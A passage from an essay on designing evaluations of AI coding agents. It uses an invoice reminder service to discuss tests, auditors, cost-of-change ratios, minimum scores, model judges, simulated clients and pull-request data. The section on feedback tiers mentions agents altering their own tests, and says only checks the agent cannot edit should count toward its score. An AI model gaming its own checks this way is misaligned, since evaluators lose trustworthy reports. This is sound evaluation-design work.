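Each history is a made-up series of invoices, payments and dates. The function `owed` calculates what the customer still owed when the email went out. It counts only payments that had reached the feed, because the service has no way to detect a cheque that is still in the bookkeeper's drawer. The test accepts any wording and any schedule. It also accepts a service that never sends anything, so a companion test must require at least one reminder for every invoice that is thirty days overdue, unless the owner has exempted the customer.

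The designers need to check that such tests accept different designs. For every task in SWE-Clar, Li and colleagues ran the tests on a reference program, a second program that behaved equivalently and a deliberately wrong one. The first two always passed and the wrong one always failed. For the reminder service, two or three programs written independently by different developers would be a stronger check, because their designs would differ in ways nobody had planned.

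An auditor then examines the delivered code for anything the tests can't detect. For example, the auditor can disable the library the owner asked for and see whether the results change, as Ma and colleagues did. A written list of invariants helps here too. In a small study described in InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* (2026), five experienced reviewers looked for faults in two AI-written banking services. Each reviewer had a detailed specification with 20 invariants for one service and only an interface description for the other.

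The reviewers found about 52% of the known faults both with and without the specification. With it, they could tie 81% of their findings to a particular invariant. Without it, they had no invariants to cite and often couldn't tell whether a behaviour was intended. The average review took 48 minutes with the specification and 27 without. For an evaluation, the extra time is probably worth it, because two auditors who cite the same invariant can compare their verdicts on very different programs. An evaluation still needs both reviewers and tests, since the reviewers missed about half the known faults but found real faults that the study's test suite had missed.

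The last part of the grade for delivery comes from the clients' own tasks. For example, the bookkeeper might want to know which customers owe more than £1,000 and haven't heard from the firm this month. The observers record whether she finds out without help and how long it takes. This evidence is separate from the tests. In a customer-service experiment, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared people's verdicts with an automatic check of the final database. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Known faults in the tasks may explain some of the mismatch. But people can also be happy with a service that is showing their invoices to strangers without their knowledge, so the evaluation needs both kinds of grade.

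Gorinova and colleagues sort such feedback into three tiers by how long it takes to arrive:

| Tier | Delay | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inner loop | Seconds to minutes | Tests, compiler errors |
| Middle loop | Minutes to hours | Reviewers' comments, simulations |
| Outer loop | Days to weeks | Accepted or reverted changes, incidents, customers' complaints |

They consider the outer loop closest to the truth, but it is slow and it is often unclear which change caused a result. They also separate feedback an agent can alter, such as its own tests, from feedback it can't. The agent building the reminder service should be free to use any feedback while working, but only checks it can't edit should count towards its score.

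### The cost of change

To measure maintainability directly, the designers need something to compare the agent's code with. They could ask experienced developers to build a second version of the service from the same brief and the same client decisions, and confirm that it passes the same tests. This is the control codebase. For each change k, the cost of change is then

cₖ = effort on change k in the agent's code / effort on the same change in the control codebase.

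A ratio of 2 means that the change took twice as much work in the agent's code. The effort includes repairing any regressions. The people or agents making the changes must be equally skilled in both codebases, so the designers should assign them at random. These numbers are invented:

| Change | Hours in the agent's code | Hours in the control codebase | cₖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add text messages | 3 | 3 | 1.0 |
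| Copy reminders to a builder's accountant | 4 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Use a different contact for each building site | 9 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Replace the firmest email with a phone list | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 18 | 12 | 1.5 |

The owner would pay for 50% more hours with the agent's code, but half of those hours come from one change. A geometric mean gives every change the same weight and lets a doubling and a halving cancel out:

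(1.0 × 2.0 × 3.0 × 0.5)^(1/4) = 3^(1/4) ≈ 1.32.

The total is a better guide to the bill, while the geometric mean better describes a typical change. The individual ratios are also worth publishing because, in this example, they show that the agent's code handles new contacts poorly but the reversal well.

The control codebase has its own peculiarities, which can affect how long changes take. If the designers commissioned two control codebases and found that the same changes took 1.3 times as long in one as in the other, a ratio of 1.3 for the agent would be very little evidence that its code is harder to change.

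Failed changes are a bigger problem because they have no final number of hours. Pan and colleagues' results show how much this matters. They took sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects and had agents make the second and third changes twice, once starting from the original developers' code and once from the agent's own earlier work. On the 325 changes that succeeded both ways, the agents used only about 3% more tokens when starting from their own code. A cost-of-change ratio based only on those changes would be 1.03, which suggests that the starting code makes almost no difference.

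But across all 1,996 comparisons, the share of changes that worked and left every earlier test passing fell from 33.6% with the developers' code to 19.6% with the agent's own. Most of the harm was therefore in failed changes, which the ratio leaves out. The designers should publish the completion rate beside the ratio and set a time limit. If an engineer gave up on the building-site contacts after 12 hours, the ratio for that change would be at least 12/3 = 4.

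It is less clear whether agents' code is hard to change when it works. In Pan and colleagues' study, about two-thirds of the agents' codebases failed at least one earlier test before the next change began. When the agents' code passed all the earlier tests, 56.6% of later changes succeeded, about the same as the 54.3% for changes to the developers' code.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, got a less favourable result. They removed working functions from existing projects, had an agent rewrite them, and kept only rewrites that passed the existing tests. Agents then tried to resolve the same issue in both versions, and did worse with the rewritten code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points. The failures were more closely linked to changes in how the code checked inputs and handled errors than to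 complexity and similar measures, which mostly didn't explain them.

The models were older than those in Pan and colleagues' study, which may explain some of the disagreement. The rewritten functions may also have behaved differently in cases that no test covered, in which case the later agents were running into hidden faults rather than untidy code. In both studies, agents made all the later changes that the researchers compared, so neither study measures how long a person would take. The handover stage therefore uses an engineer as well as an agent.

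### Minimum scores instead of an average

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one agent's service scores 95 out of 100 on five of the stages and 20 on security, while another scores 80 on all six. The averages are

(5 × 95 + 20) / 6 = 82.5 and 80,

so the service that shows customers the firm's payroll comes out ahead. The designers could give security more weight, but then the ranking would depend on weights that nobody can justify precisely. No amount of convenience in other areas would persuade the owner to accept the leak.

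Publishing the six scores separately, with a minimum for each, is safer. A service might fail if the testers can read another customer's invoices, or if restoring a backup loses a payment, even if it does well elsewhere. Cognition's "blockers" in FrontierCode apply the same idea to single patches.

Because measurements are noisy, a good service can miss a minimum by chance. If it had a 90% chance of clearing each of six minimums, independently, it would clear all six only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). The designers should therefore save strict minimums for harm that the owner couldn't easily undo, choose them before seeing any results, and repeat a stage when a service narrowly fails it.

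### Model judges and simulated clients

A full evaluation with people is expensive, so designers will want language models to do some of the grading. Models can be reliable when the question is narrow. For *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software specifications, two people judged whether specifications met 852 separate criteria. They agreed with each other 89.6% of the time, and a single model judgement agreed with one of them 89.9% of the time on average.

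When two human raters disagree, a judge can't match both, so its overall agreement rate mixes its mistakes with questions that have no settled answer. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) therefore measures a judge's agreement separately for each level of agreement among the human raters. In SLR-Eval, the two raters agreed on 763 criteria, and the majority verdict of nine model judgements matched theirs on 95.8% of these and differed on the remaining 32 or so.

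Asking a model judge broader questions is riskier. According to *Bias in the Loop* (2026), model judges' verdicts on software change with the model, the task format and the prompt wording, and weaker models often accept incorrect code. A model could reasonably check whether the reminder service's log names the invoice that failed, but it is better to let the engineer who has to extend the code judge how easy that will be.

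Less evidence supports the use of simulated clients. In the customer-service experiment, the agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, but in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Describing the differences in the simulator's prompt and instructing it to behave more like a person made some features more realistic but lowered its overall similarity score from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulators also represent some people worse than others. An agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with American speakers of Standard English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

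These were customer-service tasks, so the numbers may not apply to software clients. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* is closer to the reminder service, because its 351 real sessions involved building things such as web applications and games. The researchers deliberately degraded simulated users in ten ways, for instance by removing their constraints or telling them to accept broken work. Four existing methods of checking simulators detected at most six of the ten, and some overall scores rose when simulated users accepted broken work. The researchers' own method detected all ten, but they designed it after seeing what the others missed. None of the six simulators they compared was best on every measure.

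Recordings of real clients may be a better starting point. For *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) turned 89 recorded sessions between people and coding agents into simulated users, each with a list of what the person wanted and what had led them to ask for it. To account for the client's effort, they multiply the share of goals an agent met by

(messages from the real user + 1) / (messages from the simulated user + 1),

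leaving the opening request out of both counts. An agent that met 80% of the goals but needed nine further messages, where the real user had sent four, would score 0.8 × 5/10 = 40%. This suits a busy owner, though it treats a question that prevents a disaster the same as one about the colour of a button. The proposed evaluation therefore keeps the clients' minutes as a separate measure.

In 52% of the replays that the researchers checked, the simulated users asked for work that the real person hadn't requested. But when 16 developers read replays of their own sessions with three agents, 14 changed their ranking of the agents, so they evidently found the replays informative.

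The study with 451 people recommends using simulators for broad comparisons, repeating a smaller set of tasks with people, and reporting whether the ranking stays the same. For the reminder service, developers could test their agents on simulated clients as often as they liked, and only the final version of each agent would work with the real owner and bookkeeper.

### Few tasks and difficult replication

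Even with that compromise, a research group could probably evaluate only a handful of products. Suppose an agent met every minimum on five of ten products. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 24% to 76%, far too wide to distinguish between two good agents. An evaluation of this size is more useful for learning how products fail than for ranking the agents that built them.

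Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, expects many benchmarks to become more like case studies in real workplaces, which researchers might repeat every few months. He considers the extra cost acceptable. Adamczewski points out that human grading is more practical when there are few outputs and each already costs thousands of dollars to produce. Gorinova and colleagues respond to the objection about cost by arguing that choosing a system based on misleading scores costs more, but they give no figures.

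Replication is harder to solve with money, because a client can't forget what she has seen. Once the owner has used one agent's service, she knows that she would rather phone than send the firmest email, so she gives the next agent a much better brief. Each agent therefore needs new clients, and the differences between them add more noise. Other researchers can't repeat the first stage exactly, but they could repeat most of the later ones if the designers published the conversations, the code, the tests and the change requests. Once published, the change requests could no longer serve as hidden tests, so the next round would need new ones.

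### Evidence from real projects

A cheaper option is to study what happens to agents' code in real projects. The largest source is AIDev, a collection of pull requests by coding agents on GitHub. *Will It Survive?* (2026) reports that it contains 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories. The people in these records wanted the changes and had to live with the results, which no benchmark can fully imitate. But nobody assigned the agents to projects or tasks at random, so a difference in outcomes between two agents may have little to do with their code.

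*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) found that maintainers had merged 71.5% of a subset of 33,596 pull requests by AI coding agents. The rate ranged from 43.0% for GitHub Copilot to 82.6% for OpenAI's Codex. According to the counts in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), Codex raised the overall rate by opening almost two-thirds of the pull requests, and the other four agents together had a merge rate of only 51%.

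Half of Codex's pull requests got a decision within an hour, and half of Copilot's within 13 hours, so the two agents probably faced different kinds of review, though Codex may also have written better code. Maintainers also merged documentation changes more readily than speed improvements. Statistical models can adjust for some of these differences. The model in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) accounts for the project and the quarter of the year, but not for how hard each task was.

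Pull requests can be merged without anyone approving of the code, or rejected for reasons other than its quality. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites findings that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no record of human review and that only 35.7% of the rejected ones reflected a clear failure by the agent. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) notes that others were abandoned or duplicated someone else's work. It also cites a fairer comparison, in which projects merged pull requests made with Claude Code less often than ones the same people had written themselves.

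What happens to code after a merge should be more informative, but published studies disagree about whether agents' code lasts longer than people's. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested how much the answer depends on the method by following 854,139 lines of code and running 88 versions of the analysis. Code from agents that people supervise closely, mostly Copilot, tended to stay unmodified for longer than human code.

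For Devin, which works more autonomously, the result depended on the statistical method. When the researchers treated every line as independent, Devin's code appeared to be modified sooner in 15 of 22 analyses across projects. When they accounted for the similarity of lines from the same project, this was true in only three, no more than expected by chance. The correction makes sense because a maintainer can delete a file of 1,000 lines in a single decision.

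A fair comparison also excludes most of the data. After the researchers limited AIDev to suitable projects with both agent and human contributions, 1,470 merged agent pull requests remained. And code can survive for bad reasons, such as when nobody uses the feature or developers are afraid to change it.

Reverts and incidents have similar weaknesses. A team may revert a good change because plans changed, and a service that hides its errors will have few recorded incidents. Most of these records also concern changes to established open-source projects, so they are weak evidence of how well an agent would build a new service from the owner's paragraph.

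Field trials may be most useful for testing the staged evaluation itself. Gorinova and colleagues suggest using outer-loop results to decide which of the faster signals to trust. If several small firms ran the delivered services for a year, the designers could check whether the services that had been easier to change in the evaluation were also cheaper to maintain, and whether those that had done well in the drills failed to send reminders on fewer mornings.
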